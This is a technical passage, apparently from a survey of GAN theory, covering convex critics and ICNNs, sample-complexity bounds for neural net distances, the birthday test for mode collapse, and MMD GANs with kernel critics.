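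The test measured the average squared error of a learned map as a percentage of the target's variance. A perfect map scores 0, and a map that sends everything to the target mean scores 100. All the networks had the same type of architecture, except that the unconstrained ones had no sign restrictions on their weights.

| Method | Networks | 16 dimensions | 64 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
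| Min-max game of Makkuva and colleagues | Convex | 3.1 | 10.1 (then diverged) | 2.7 (then diverged) |
| Similar min-max game | Unconstrained | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 (then diverged) |
| Penalty instead of a game | Convex | 3.3 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Best map between Gaussian approximations | None | 41.6 | 63.9 | 67.4 |

Gradient training can therefore find a good convex function when one exists. All three network methods came far closer to the correct map than the Gaussian approximation. But the convexity constraint did not reliably make the maps more accurate. From 4 to 64 dimensions, the unconstrained game had lower error than the convex one, even though Korotin and colleagues warn that their construction may slightly favour ICNNs.

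The evidence on stability is also mixed. In the direction shown in the table, the convex game began to diverge at 64 dimensions and the unconstrained one at 128. With source and target exchanged, the unconstrained game diverged from the start at 128 and 256 dimensions, while the convex one did not diverge. Korotin and colleagues suggest that choosing the settings more carefully might prevent some of these failures.

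They repeated the test on 64-by-64 images of faces. The unconstrained methods used standard image architectures in this test, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the constraint. On the hardest of three image pairs, the convex method had an error of 1.7%, and the unconstrained game had an error of 2.2% in one direction and 1.4% in the other.

Finally, Korotin and colleagues used the methods as critics to train face generators. The convex method gave the worst images, which they attribute to its convolutional ICNN. Another method gave good images even though it had failed the map test, with an error of 95% or more on every image pair. They suspect that it minimises some other measure of difference that happens to suit images. So a critic that computes its intended distance accurately is not necessarily a better critic for a GAN.

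### Convex in the input but not in the weights

The game's objective is linear in f and, for a convex f, convex in the map ∇g, so the game would be well behaved if training could adjust these functions directly. Gradient training adjusts the networks' weights instead, and the objective is neither convex nor concave in the weights. For example, the one-unit convex network f(x) = a · max(0, wx), with a and w non-negative, outputs aw at x = 1, and this product is neither convex nor concave in a and w jointly.

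- The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 0, but their midpoint (1, 1) gives 1. The output is therefore not convex in the weights.
- The weights (0, 0) and (2, 2) give 0 and 4, but their midpoint gives 1, which is less than the average of 2. The output is therefore not concave either.

The exact program for convex critics avoids this problem, because averaging two solutions gives another solution.

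Training can be easy or hard whether or not the problem over functions is well behaved. The convex-network method in the table that used a penalty instead of a game never diverged in the Gaussian tests, although its penalty, which keeps the two learned maps close to inverses of each other, makes the problem non-convex. Makkuva and colleagues point out that this is true even when the networks can represent any function.

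### Convexity by penalty

*Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (Drygala, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2025) moves convexity from the critic to the generator. Its Brenier GAN has an ordinary discriminator and a generator G = ∇φ, where φ is a network with a single output. If φ is convex and G reproduces the data distribution, then G is the optimal map from noise to data by Brenier's theorem. The hidden units compute max(0, s)³ so that φ has continuous second derivatives, which determine the density of the generated samples.

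The weights of φ can have any sign. A penalty encourages convexity by comparing φ at the midpoint of two random points U and U′ with its average at the two points:

E max( 0, φ((U + U′)/2) − ½φ(U) − ½φ(U′) + (κ/8)|U − U′|² ).

κ sets the minimum curvature. For example, with κ = 0.1 and the points 0 and 1, the function x²/2 has no penalty, because −0.125 + 0.0125 is negative. The function −x²/2 has a penalty of 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.1375. Training adds γ times the average penalty over a few random pairs of points to the GAN loss.

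Drygala and colleagues proved that this procedure is consistent when the data's density is smooth and positive everywhere on the unit cube. They bounded the Jensen–Shannon divergence between data and generator by the sum of four errors, which come from the limited generator class, the limited discriminator class, the finite sample and imperfect training. For any ε, they can choose network classes so that the divergence ends up at most 2ε above the training error as the sample grows. They gave no convergence rate and did not bound the training error, so the theorem doesn't show whether gradient methods can find the solution.

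They also showed that if γ is large enough and there are enough samples, only strongly convex potentials can minimise the loss. However, the γ in their proof is inversely proportional to a lower bound on the penalty of any potential that is not convex enough. That bound comes from pairs of points inside a ball of radius less than 1/6, and the share of such pairs shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For 32-by-32 greyscale images, which have 1,024 dimensions, the bound is below 10^(−3000). The experiments used γ between 0.001 and 1.

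Random midpoints are also a coarse test in high dimensions. The image experiments drew noise from the cube [−1, 1]^1024, where two random points are typically 26 apart. For the bowl |x|²/2, the midpoint value then lies about 85 below the average of the two end values. Adding ripples that raise and lower the bowl by up to 40 could make it non-convex, but a typical pair would still have no penalty. The penalty almost disappeared during training and when Drygala and colleagues evaluated it on 1,000 random inputs, but this does not rule out non-convexity over short distances. Clipping the hidden weights of an ICNN guarantees convexity everywhere, in any dimension.

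In two dimensions, with a target of seven Gaussians, the learned potential was convex for γ = 0.1 but not for 0.06 or less. The generated distribution was nearly the same in all cases, so the generator could fit the data without a convex potential.

In their image experiments, Drygala and colleagues trained on one class at a time, such as the digit 4, T-shirts or toy trucks. Without the penalty, the generated T-shirts were often plain white and the trucks tended to face the same way. With it, the images were more varied but noisier or less detailed. They judged this by eye and reported no image-quality scores.

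A strongly convex potential limits mode collapse in principle, because its gradient keeps two points at least κ times their original distance apart. But for the T-shirts κ was 0.0001, so points 26 apart could end up 0.0026 apart, and this limit is far too weak to explain the greater variety.

### What the sign constraint costs

A built-in constraint guarantees convexity, but it also excludes some convex functions that an unconstrained network of the same size can compute. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) showed in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer are an exception. Where a single unit switches on, the slope changes by that unit's output weight times its input weights, so the function can be convex there only if the output weight is non-negative.

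With two hidden layers it does happen. Write p = max(0, x₁) and q = max(0, x₂). Gagneux and colleagues gave the example

max(0, −p + q − 1) + max(0, 2p + q − 0.5).

The weight −1 on p violates the ICNN constraint. The sum is still convex, because whenever the first term is positive, the second is too, and its 2p outweighs the −p. However, no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units can compute this function.

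*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck et al., 2025) proves that an ICNN with ReLU units needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, however wide the layers are, whereas an unrestricted ReLU network needs only two for any n. Even in three dimensions, for every depth k there is a convex function that an unrestricted network can compute with two hidden layers but an ICNN cannot compute with k. These results concern exact computation, so a shallower ICNN may still approximate these functions well.

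An input convex maxout network (ICMN) avoids the first problem, since one unit with n linear functions computes the maximum of n numbers. But Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, found convex functions for which maxout units do not help. One comes from the matching problem, which is to find the set of edges in a graph that has the greatest total weight when no two edges may share an endpoint. This greatest weight is a maximum of linear functions of the edge weights, one for each possible matching, so it is convex. A classical algorithm computes it in polynomial time, but any ICMN that computes it needs exponentially many units.

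An input convex network can be evaluated by solving a linear program. The program replaces each unit with a variable that must be at least as large as each of the unit's linear functions, and minimises the output. Because later weights are non-negative, minimising pushes every variable down to the maximum of those functions. A small network for matching would therefore give a small linear program for matching, which Rothvoß proved in 2017 does not exist.

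Hertrich and Loho extend the bound to approximate computation and suggest that ICNNs may not be the best way to enforce convexity. However, nobody has shown that unconstrained networks can solve matching with fewer units, and a GAN critic doesn't particularly need to compute such functions.

### Discriminators that make training convex

For some very simple discriminators, training becomes a convex problem. In *Hidden Convexity of Wasserstein GANs*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2022) studied critics with one hidden layer, D(x) = Σ v_j σ(⟨u_j, x⟩), where each u_j has length at most one and the objective subtracts β|v_j| for each unit. Let s_j be the difference between unit j's total output on the real samples and on the generated ones. The unit then contributes s_j v_j − β|v_j|. If |s_j| is above β, the critic can increase this without limit by scaling up a v_j with the same sign as s_j.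 Otherwise, v_j = 0 is optimal. The game thus reduces to the constraint that the generator must keep |s_j| at or below β for every possible unit.

What the constraint requires depends on the activation σ.

- With σ(t) = t, the summed real and generated samples must nearly agree, so the generator only has to match the mean.
- With σ(t) = t², the matrices of summed products of coordinates must nearly agree, which amounts to matching covariances when the means are zero.
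- With ReLU, the two sets of samples must have similar sums on the parts that a hyperplane cuts off.

In the quadratic case, Sahiner and colleagues derived a closed-form solution for the generated samples with the smallest total squared length. These samples keep the main directions of the data, but each eigenvalue of the matrix is reduced by β, stopping at zero. For example, if the data has eigenvalues 10, 4 and 1 and β = 2, the generated samples have eigenvalues 8, 2 and 0. A second convex problem then finds a ReLU generator with one hidden layer that produces these samples.

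The theorem requires more hidden units than the number of noise inputs times the data dimension. For 50,000 noise inputs and CIFAR-10 images, that is about 154 million. The second problem also has a separate block of variables for each on/off pattern a ReLU unit can have across the noise inputs. For ten-dimensional noise, the bound on the number of patterns is of order 10³⁸. The running time is polynomial in the number of noise inputs when the noise dimension is fixed, but solving the problem exactly at this size is infeasible.

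With ReLU discriminators, the problem is in general still a convex-concave game between two players, with constraints that involve both. It reduces to ordinary convex optimisation in special cases such as one-dimensional data. The quadratic discriminator is easier to train against but detects fewer differences between distributions. Even with an added linear term, it cannot distinguish a fair coin flip between −1 and +1 from the uniform distribution with the same mean and variance, whereas a single ReLU unit can.

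## Neural networks with a fixed number of parameters

In nearly all GANs, the critic is a neural network with a fixed architecture and a fixed number of weights, p. The number of samples needed to estimate the resulting neural net distance is roughly proportional to p, whatever the dimension of the data. But the distance can be close to zero even when the generator produces only a limited number of distinct images. Tests on real GANs in 2017 found generators with this fault, although researchers disagree about whether the discriminator class or the training causes it.

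### How many samples are enough

Arora and colleagues proved the main result for a family of objectives. Each discriminator D is determined by p weights, which form a vector in the unit ball, and outputs scores between 0 and 1. A concave function φ converts these scores into payoffs. The objective is the average of φ(D(x)) on real data plus the average of φ(1 − D(x)) on generated data. Choosing φ(t) = t gives the neural net distance, and choosing the logarithm gives the original GAN. The theorem requires φ to stay between −Δ and Δ and have slope at most L_φ. These conditions exclude the plain logarithm but allow the slightly shifted version often used in GAN training. The rate at which a discriminator's output changes with its weights is also bounded, by a constant L.

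Their Theorem 3.1 compares μ and ν with samples of m points from each. If

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

for a certain universal constant c, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−p) the measured distance is within ε of the true one. The proof reduces infinitely many networks to a finite list.

1. Choose a finite list of weight vectors such that every vector in the ball lies within ε/(8LL_φ) of one on the list. The logarithm of the list's length is at most of order p log(LL_φ p/ε).
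2. For any one network, the average payoff over m samples misses the true average by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/(32Δ²)). (The paper prints 2 instead of 32, which affects only c.)
3. Add up these probabilities over the whole list. The total stays below exp(−p) once m reaches the stated size.
4. Any other network has a neighbour on the list whose payoffs differ from its own by at most ε/8. Replacing the network by this neighbour changes the true average and the sample average by at most ε/8 each, so every network's error is at most ε/2.

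The same argument applies to the generated samples. The two errors add up to at most ε for every discriminator, including the best one.

For a network with p = 10⁶ weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 10⁸. With φ(t) = t and L = 1, carrying the constants through the proof gives a requirement of about 5 billion samples. L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the requirement depends only on its logarithm, so an L of one million increases it only to about 16 billion. By comparison, CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, has about 200,000 images, and the LSUN collection of bedroom photographs has about 3 million. The bound of Zhang and colleagues, in which the error grows with p instead of √p, would require about 10¹⁷ samples.

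These sample sizes are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough. Bounds that depend on the size of the weights rather than their number can be smaller.

The theorem's guarantee holds even though GAN training uses the same real images at every step. Reuse would normally invalidate a guarantee that assumes fresh samples, because the generator comes to depend on the images. But the error bound for the real images holds for all discriminators at once and does not involve the generator, so only the generated samples have to be new at each step. Arora and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to any training run with at most e^p steps, which is no restriction in practice.

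### Too few distinct images

The theorem also applies when the second distribution is a sample from the first. Arora and colleagues state in Corollary 3.2 that if m is as large as above, the neural net distance between μ and its empirical distribution μ̂_m is at most ε. A generator that picks at random from about p log(p/ε)/ε² fixed images can therefore be nearly optimal, even if the real distribution has an unlimited variety of images.

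More real data does not help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its number of weights. Comparing generated images with the training set does not reveal the problem either, because the fixed images can be any fresh draw from μ and need not include any training images.

The corollary proves only that the objective does not force the generator to match the full variety of the real distribution. With p = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, it concerns generators with at least 10⁸ distinct images, many more than a typical training set contains, so it does not imply that a GAN will produce less variety than its training data.

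The same counting argument helps explain why generators often fool their discriminators. Arora and colleagues proved that a mixture of about p log(p/ε)/ε² generators, each producing almost a single point, can keep every discriminator within ε of random guessing. One network with roughly p²/ε² weights can imitate the mixture. This led them to propose MIX+GAN, which trains a few generators and discriminators together. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five raised the Inception Score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN five times as large reached 7.34. The score is higher when the images are varied and a classifier can label each one confidently. Real images score 11.24.

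Some GANs also train an encoder, which maps images back to the generator's noise input. Their discriminator receives each image paired with a noise vector, and researchers hoped that this would prevent mode collapse. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, constructed a counterexample for images in which a small share of the pixels, such as every hundredth, contains random noise.

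- The encoder simply reads out the noisy pixels and returns them as the noise vector.
- The generator divides all possible noise vectors into regions of equal probability and stores one image for each region. Given a noise vector, it outputs the stored image for that region with the vector written into the noisy pixels.

The noisy pixels match the noise vector in both kinds of pair. With about p log²(p/ε)/ε² stored images, no discriminator with p weights can separate the two kinds by more than ε, even though the codes contain no information about what the images show.

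### The birthday test

These theorems show that solutions with little variety exist, but not that training finds them. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) proposed a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can produce N different images, all equally likely, a batch of about √N is likely to contain a duplicate. The test has four steps.

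1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Let a program find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Inspect these pairs by eye for near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If duplicates are common, estimate the number of distinct images as at most about s².

On CelebA, DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, produced a duplicate in at least half of all batches of 400 faces, which suggests that it generates fewer than about 160,000 distinct images, below the size of the training set. A three-part MIX+GAN did no better. With ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder, duplicates became this common only in batches of 1,000, which suggests up to a million distinct images. ALI's images were more varied, although the encoder does not guarantee this.

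The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. For CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a GAN trained with class labels. They needed batches of 500 to find duplicates among aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. A batch size of 50 suggests that the GAN produces about 2,500 distinct images each of cars and frogs, while CIFAR-10 has 6,000 of each.

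Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated variety grew almost linearly with the number of weights before levelling off, as expected if discriminator size limits variety. They call this a crude first test. The absolute numbers fit the theory less well. At ε = 0.1, p/ε² equals 160,000 only for p = 1,600, and even their smallest discriminator had more than 10,000 weights. Either the discriminators detected much less than the theory allows, or training did not find the best ones.

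One weakness of the test is that its birthday calculation assumes all images are equally likely, as the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. Suppose a generator outputs one image 1% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. Half of all batches of 168 images then contain a duplicate, although the generator's variety is unlimited. This example contradicts Arora and Zhang's theorem that frequent duplicates imply that almost all the probability lies on a small set of images. Arora and Zhang acknowledge that uneven probabilities can mislead the test, but argue that such unevenness would itself be a failure of training.

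Arora and Zhang also do not report a control test on real photographs. CelebA contains about 18 pictures of each of some 11,000 people, so 400 random pictures would include about seven pairs showing the same person. The person inspecting the pairs has to distinguish these from duplicates. The test did not work for blurry images, and for bedrooms it mostly found corrupted images that shared one noise pattern. These images made up 43 of 900 samples.

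*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced visual inspection with FaceNet, a network for checking whether two pictures show the same face. The paper's GAN, trained on 20,000 images, produced an estimated 60,000 distinct faces.

| GAN | Training images | Estimated distinct images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 200,000 | 160,000 | 0.8 |
| MIX+GAN with three parts | 200,000 | 160,000 | 0.8 |
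| ALI | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Attribute-guided GAN | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3 |

The newer GAN has a better ratio than DCGAN but produces fewer distinct faces in total. The two estimates are not directly comparable because FaceNet may count different pictures of similar faces as duplicates.

The review also describes a test that does not rely on duplicates. It trains a new discriminator on real images the GAN has never seen, then measures how well this discriminator separates other unseen real images from generated ones. The test can reveal that the original discriminator was badly trained. But the new discriminator also has a limited number of weights, so Corollary 3.2 still applies.

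### One neuron is enough in principle

Zhang and colleagues proved that even critics with a single ReLU unit, max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b), can distinguish any two different distributions on a bounded region, so Corollary 3.2 does not mean that the neural net distance between such distributions is exactly zero. If every such critic has the same average under μ and ν, then so does every weighted sum of these critics. Such sums can approximate any continuous function, so every continuous function has the same average under both distributions, which is possible only if μ = ν. Weight vectors of length one are enough, because scaling w and b together by a positive factor only scales the output.

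Whether a class can distinguish distributions therefore depends on its linear span, the set of all weighted sums of its members. Because the weights may be negative, single ReLU units can distinguish the two distributions in Pinelis's triangle example, although sums with non-negative weights could not show that one fails to dominate the other.

The difficulty is that the difference may be very small. If a function g is a weighted sum of critics, the gap in its averages is at most the neural net distance times the total size of the weights. For example, consider a tent-shaped function on a line that rises from 0 at −0.1 to 1 at 0 and falls back to 0 at 0.1. It equals

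10 max(0, x + 0.1) − 20 max(0, x) + 10 max(0, x − 0.1),

so the weights total 40. If no single unit has a gap above 0.01, the gap for the tent is at most 0.4. For a tent a tenth as wide, the bound is 4, which is useless because the tent's values lie between 0 and 1. The neural net distance can thus be small even if the distributions differ considerably in their fine detail.

Zhang and colleagues used this argument to bound the bounded Lipschitz distance in d dimensions. This distance is the IPM of functions that are bounded by one and 1-Lipschitz. Up to constants and logarithms, it is at most the single-unit distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3). Ignoring those factors, a single-unit distance of 0.01 in ten dimensions guarantees only that the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most about 0.49. The single-unit distance can be estimated with an error of order m^(−1/2), so with perfect training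 and a generator class that contains μ, the bounded Lipschitz distance shrinks like m^(−1/(d+3)).

With constants set to one, this bound requires 10¹³ samples to reach an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions, compared with 10¹⁰ when training minimises the bounded Lipschitz distance directly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is hard to estimate by any method. Larger networks improve the guarantee because they can express a given function with smaller total weights.

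They also derived a condition under which a small neural net distance implies a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If μ and ν have densities ρ_μ and ρ_ν, then

KL(μ‖ν) + KL(ν‖μ) = E_μ log(ρ_μ/ρ_ν) − E_ν log(ρ_μ/ρ_ν).

The right-hand side is the gap in average score for the critic log(ρ_μ/ρ_ν). If the networks can express this critic with moderate weights, a small neural net distance implies that both KL divergences are small. Image data often have extremely peaked densities or no density at all, so the log ratio may be huge or undefined. According to Zhang and colleagues, this may explain why some GANs assign lower likelihood to test data as their training loss improves.

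### Discriminators matched to the generator

A critic built from x and x² misses some differences between distributions, but it can distinguish any two Gaussians on a line, because a Gaussian is determined by its mean and variance. A small discriminator class can therefore be enough if the generator can produce only certain distributions. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) developed this idea into a reply to Arora and colleagues in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*. They looked for classes whose distance is small only if the Wasserstein distance is also small, for every distribution in a given generator family. They call this property restricted approximability.

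For Gaussians in d dimensions, critics with a single ReLU unit have this property up to a factor of order √d. For example, in 100 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between two mean-zero Gaussians, one with variance 1 in every direction and the other with variance 4, is about 10. The output of a single ReLU unit depends on only one direction, and the largest gap between its average outputs on the two Gaussians is 0.4.

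For neural network generators, Bai and colleagues used the log density ratio from Zhang and colleagues' condition as the critic. They assumed the generator is invertible, with as many noise inputs as outputs and limits on how much each layer can stretch or shrink its input. Running such a generator backwards gives the density at any point. A discriminator slightly deeper than the generator can therefore compute the log density ratio between any two distributions in the family. A small neural net distance then implies small KL divergences, which for these generators imply a small Wasserstein distance.

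The Wasserstein distance between data and generator is at most of order √e, where e is the sum of the training error and the estimation error. For n samples, the estimation error is of order √(d⁴ log n / n) when all noise inputs have variance one. The table shows what these bounds imply for a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, assuming perfect training and constants equal to one, alongside the result from the general n^(−1/d) rate.

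| Dimension d | Matched discriminators | All 1-Lipschitz critics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3,072 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10³⁰⁷² |

The requirement grows only polynomially with the dimension, but at the size of CIFAR-10 images it is still far beyond any dataset.

This result is consistent with Corollary 3.2, because a generator that picks from a fixed list of images is not invertible and so lies outside the family. The guarantee also assumes that a generator in the family produced the real data. Bai and colleagues point out that some restriction on the generator is unavoidable. An arbitrary network could probably compute a pseudorandom function, whose output no polynomial-time discriminator can distinguish from true randomness.

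Invertible generators spread their output over the whole space, whereas natural images probably lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Bai and colleagues therefore also studied generators whose noise vectors have fewer dimensions than the images, but which never map two noise vectors to the same image. The KL divergence can be infinite for these generators, so they added Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them. With a suitable discriminator class, if the resulting distance is small, the Wasserstein distance is again small, and the number of samples needed is still polynomial in the dimension.

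Bai and colleagues tested whether ordinary discriminators also have this property by training GANs on two curves in the plane, a circle and a spiral. The generator and discriminator each had two hidden layers of 50 units. During training, they repeatedly measured the neural net distance by training a new discriminator from scratch, and they computed the Wasserstein distance separately. Both distances were large at first and fell together as the samples came to match the curves. With invertible generators, the neural net distance also tracked the KL divergence.

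From this they conjecture that real GANs lack variety because training fails to find good discriminators, rather than because the discriminator class is too small. They add that a well-trained discriminator can often distinguish a finished GAN's images from real ones, which would not happen if training had minimised the neural net distance. The experiments on curves are weaker evidence, since small networks can easily detect missing parts of a curve in two dimensions. Arora and Zhang's finding that variety grew with discriminator size fits either explanation, because a larger network may also be easier to train.

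### What a restricted discriminator minimises

Liu and colleagues extended their result about matching average features, which does not depend on the divergence, to neural networks with smooth activations and a linear last layer. If the earlier weights are fixed, the last layer forms weighted sums of fixed features. Training the earlier weights as well searches over all the features they can produce. A distribution is therefore optimal exactly when every network in the class has the same average output under it as under the data.

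The choice of divergence does not affect which distributions are optimal. The objective equals the gap in average score minus a penalty that depends on the divergence. Suppose some critic has a gap of 0.1, and multiply its varying part by a small number t. The gap becomes 0.1t, while the penalty is roughly proportional to t² near t = 0. If the penalty is t²/2, the objective at t = 0.1 is 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. Any mismatch in averages therefore raises the objective above zero, by an amount that depends on the divergence.

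When no available generator matches all the averages, the divergence does affect the result. Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, showed how. For the original GAN with a restricted class F, up to constants, the generator minimises

min over Q of ( JS(ν, Q) + sup over f in F of (E_μ f − E_Q f) ),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and Q ranges over all distributions. The generator's distribution ν has to be close to some Q whose averages are close to those of the data. If F contains all weighted sums of its members, any mismatch in averages makes the second term infinite. Q must then match the data's averages exactly, and training minimises the divergence between ν and the nearest distribution that does so.

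With the features x and x², for example, a coin-flip generator has a loss of zero on uniform data with the same mean and variance, because Q can be the coin flip itself. If the generator's variance differs from the data's, Q has to differ from ν, and the loss is positive. Adding features shrinks the set of distributions that Q can be. Once only μ remains in that set, the loss is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between generator and data.

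For a Wasserstein GAN, the Wasserstein distance replaces JS in the formula. If all critics in F are 1-Lipschitz, Q = ν is optimal by the triangle inequality, so the formula reduces to d_F(μ, ν).

The theorem requires F to be a convex set, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. For the original GAN, the requirement applies to the logarithms of the discriminator's outputs. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes the condition as a restriction to convex functions, which is a different requirement. For instance, the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions is convex, although most of the functions in it are not.

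Networks of one architecture generally do not form a convex set, because the average of two networks may need a larger network. Farnia and Tse therefore apply the theorem to all weighted averages of networks. They prove that a plain average of order d log(1/ε)/ε² networks can approximate any such weighted average to within ε, if the networks' scores and slopes and the size of the data are bounded. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 0.1, this is about 300,000 networks, ignoring constants and the logarithm. In practice, they suggest averaging several discriminators. Allowing averages does not change an IPM, because the gap of an average is the average of the gaps, which cannot exceed the largest gap.

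The same theory explains why limiting the discriminator's slope can help the original GAN. If the real data lie at 0 and the generator's output at θ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than 0, so it provides no gradient to move the generator towards the data. Farnia and Tse proved that if the discriminator is 1-Lipschitz before its final conversion to a probability, the GAN instead minimises the Wasserstein distance from the generator's distribution to an intermediate distribution plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the data, with the intermediate distribution chosen to make the total as small as possible. In the example this total is at most |θ|, so it falls to zero as the generator's output approaches the data.

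## Critics limited by a norm

A critic class can generalise well without having a fixed number of parameters. Describing every function in a kernel space would take infinitely many parameters, but limiting the critic's norm there gives the parametric rate and a formula for the best critic. With a fixed kernel, however, this critic detects many differences between images only weakly. GANs therefore mostly use deep networks and limit their weights, slopes or scores. These limits make training more stable but do not guarantee good generalisation, and the trained critics estimate the Wasserstein distance poorly.

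### The best critic in a kernel space

A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is

k(x, y) = exp( −|x − y|² / (2σ²) ),

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x held fixed, k(x, ·) is a bump centred on x. The kernel space consists of all weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of these sums. Its inner product is defined by ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x, y), so that ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = f(x) for every f in the space. The critic class is the unit ball, which contains all functions of norm at most one.

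Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, give the best critic in closed form. It follows in three steps.

1. Averaging f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ over μ gives E_μ f = ⟨f, m_μ⟩, where m_μ is the average bump, m_μ(y) = E_μ k(X, y).
2. The gap E_μ f − E_ν f is therefore ⟨f, m_μ − m_ν⟩.
3. Among functions of norm one, this inner product is largest when f points in the direction of m_μ − m_ν.

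The best critic is thus proportional to E_μ k(X, y) − E_ν k(Y, y). It scores a point by how much more similar it is to real data than to generated data. The largest gap is the length of m_μ − m_ν, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from μ, and Y and Y′ from ν. Computing it from samples takes only averages over pairs of points, so there is no search that could fail.

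For example, let μ put all its mass at 0, and let ν put half at −1 and half at +1. With σ = 1, the three averages are 1, 0.568 and 0.607, and the MMD is 0.60. If ν's points move to −0.01 and +0.01, the MMD falls to 0.00009, while the Wasserstein distance is still 0.01. The critics in the unit ball are too smooth to separate the two distributions by much at this scale.

### Why the kernel ball generalises

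For given signs σ_i, the critic that correlates best with them also has a closed form, and its correlation is the length of (1/m) Σ σ_i k(X_i, ·). If we square this length and average over the signs, the products of two different signs cancel and (1/m²) Σ k(X_i, X_i) remains. If k(x, x) never exceeds one, this is at most 1/m, so the Rademacher complexity is at most 1/√m in any dimension.

A kernel critic can still place a bump on every training point, but the bound on its norm limits their height. If the bumps barely overlap, m bumps of height h have a combined norm of h√m, so with a norm of at most 1, h cannot exceed 1/√m. For 50,000 points, this limit is 0.0045, whereas the memorising convex critic could reach 0.88 at every point.

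Zhang and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. If k(x, x) is at most C_k, then with probability at least 1 − δ

excess error ≤ 2(2 + √(2 log(1/δ))) √C_k / √m + ε,

where ε is again the training tolerance. For a kernel bounded by one and 95% confidence, the first term is about 8.9/√m, or 0.04 at m = 50,000. The largest possible MMD with a Gaussian kernel is √2. Unlike the bounds for neural networks, this one gives useful information for a dataset of ordinary size.

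The kernel critic also ranks the three generators correctly, unlike the Wasserstein distance. The table uses the same Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 training points and σ = 1.

| Generator | MMD to the training points | MMD to μ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the training points | 0 | 0.0036 |
| Always outputs the origin | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Samples from μ itself | 0.0036 | 0 |

The generator with no variety now scores more than a hundred times worse than the perfect one. Copying still gives the best score, but only by 0.0036.

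### What a fixed kernel misses

Suppose a generator reproduces this Gaussian except that one of the 3,072 coordinates is always zero. The MMD between its output distribution and μ is 0.00017, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ when squared. An unbiased estimate of the squared MMD from 50,000 samples of each distribution has a standard error of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is too large to detect the difference. A critic that depends only on this coordinate would reveal the difference after a few samples.

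Changing σ does not solve the problem. With σ = 0.1, the similarity of a typical pair of points is about 10⁻⁴³, so the critic gives the generator almost no gradient. With a very large σ, the MMD is approximately the distance between the two means divided by σ, so it misses differences in spread.

Bińkowski and colleagues point out that the Gaussian kernel and its derivatives decay exponentially, which causes serious problems in high dimensions. They prefer the rational quadratic kernel, (1 + |x − y|²/(2α))^(−α), which decays more slowly. At a distance of 10, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 is about 2 × 10⁻²², while a rational quadratic kernel with α = 1 is about 0.02. Both kernels depend only on the distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of whether two photographs look alike.

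### Learning the kernel

An MMD GAN first passes each image through a network h_θ and then applies a fixed kernel to the network's outputs. It trains the weights θ to make the discrepancy as large as possible, so the generator minimises

sup over θ of MMD²( h_θ(μ), h_θ(ν) ),

where h_θ(μ) is the distribution of the network's output on real data. An earlier paper, *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), had found that choosing the kernel to maximise a statistical test's power detects differences better than a standard Gaussian kernel.

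Learning the kernel enlarges the critic class to all kernel critics applied to all networks h_θ, so the guarantee of 0.04 no longer holds. Bińkowski and colleagues showed that the estimated squared MMD and its gradients are unbiased when θ is fixed. But choosing θ from the same finite data makes the estimate biased, just as choosing the critic does in a Wasserstein GAN.

MMD GANs still have an advantage over Wasserstein GANs because, even with θ fixed, their closed-form critic adapts as the generator moves. Suppose the real data lie at 0, the generator outputs q > 0, and a Wasserstein critic has learned to separate them with a straight line. If training holds this critic fixed, the generator can keep improving its score by moving past 0 towards −∞. In an MMD GAN with fixed θ, matching the data is always optimal.

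Bińkowski and colleagues compared MMD GANs to a Wasserstein GAN trained with a gradient penalty. The table gives FIDs for 64-by-64 bedroom photographs, with critics that had either 16 or 64 filters in their first layer. Real test images scored 2.5.

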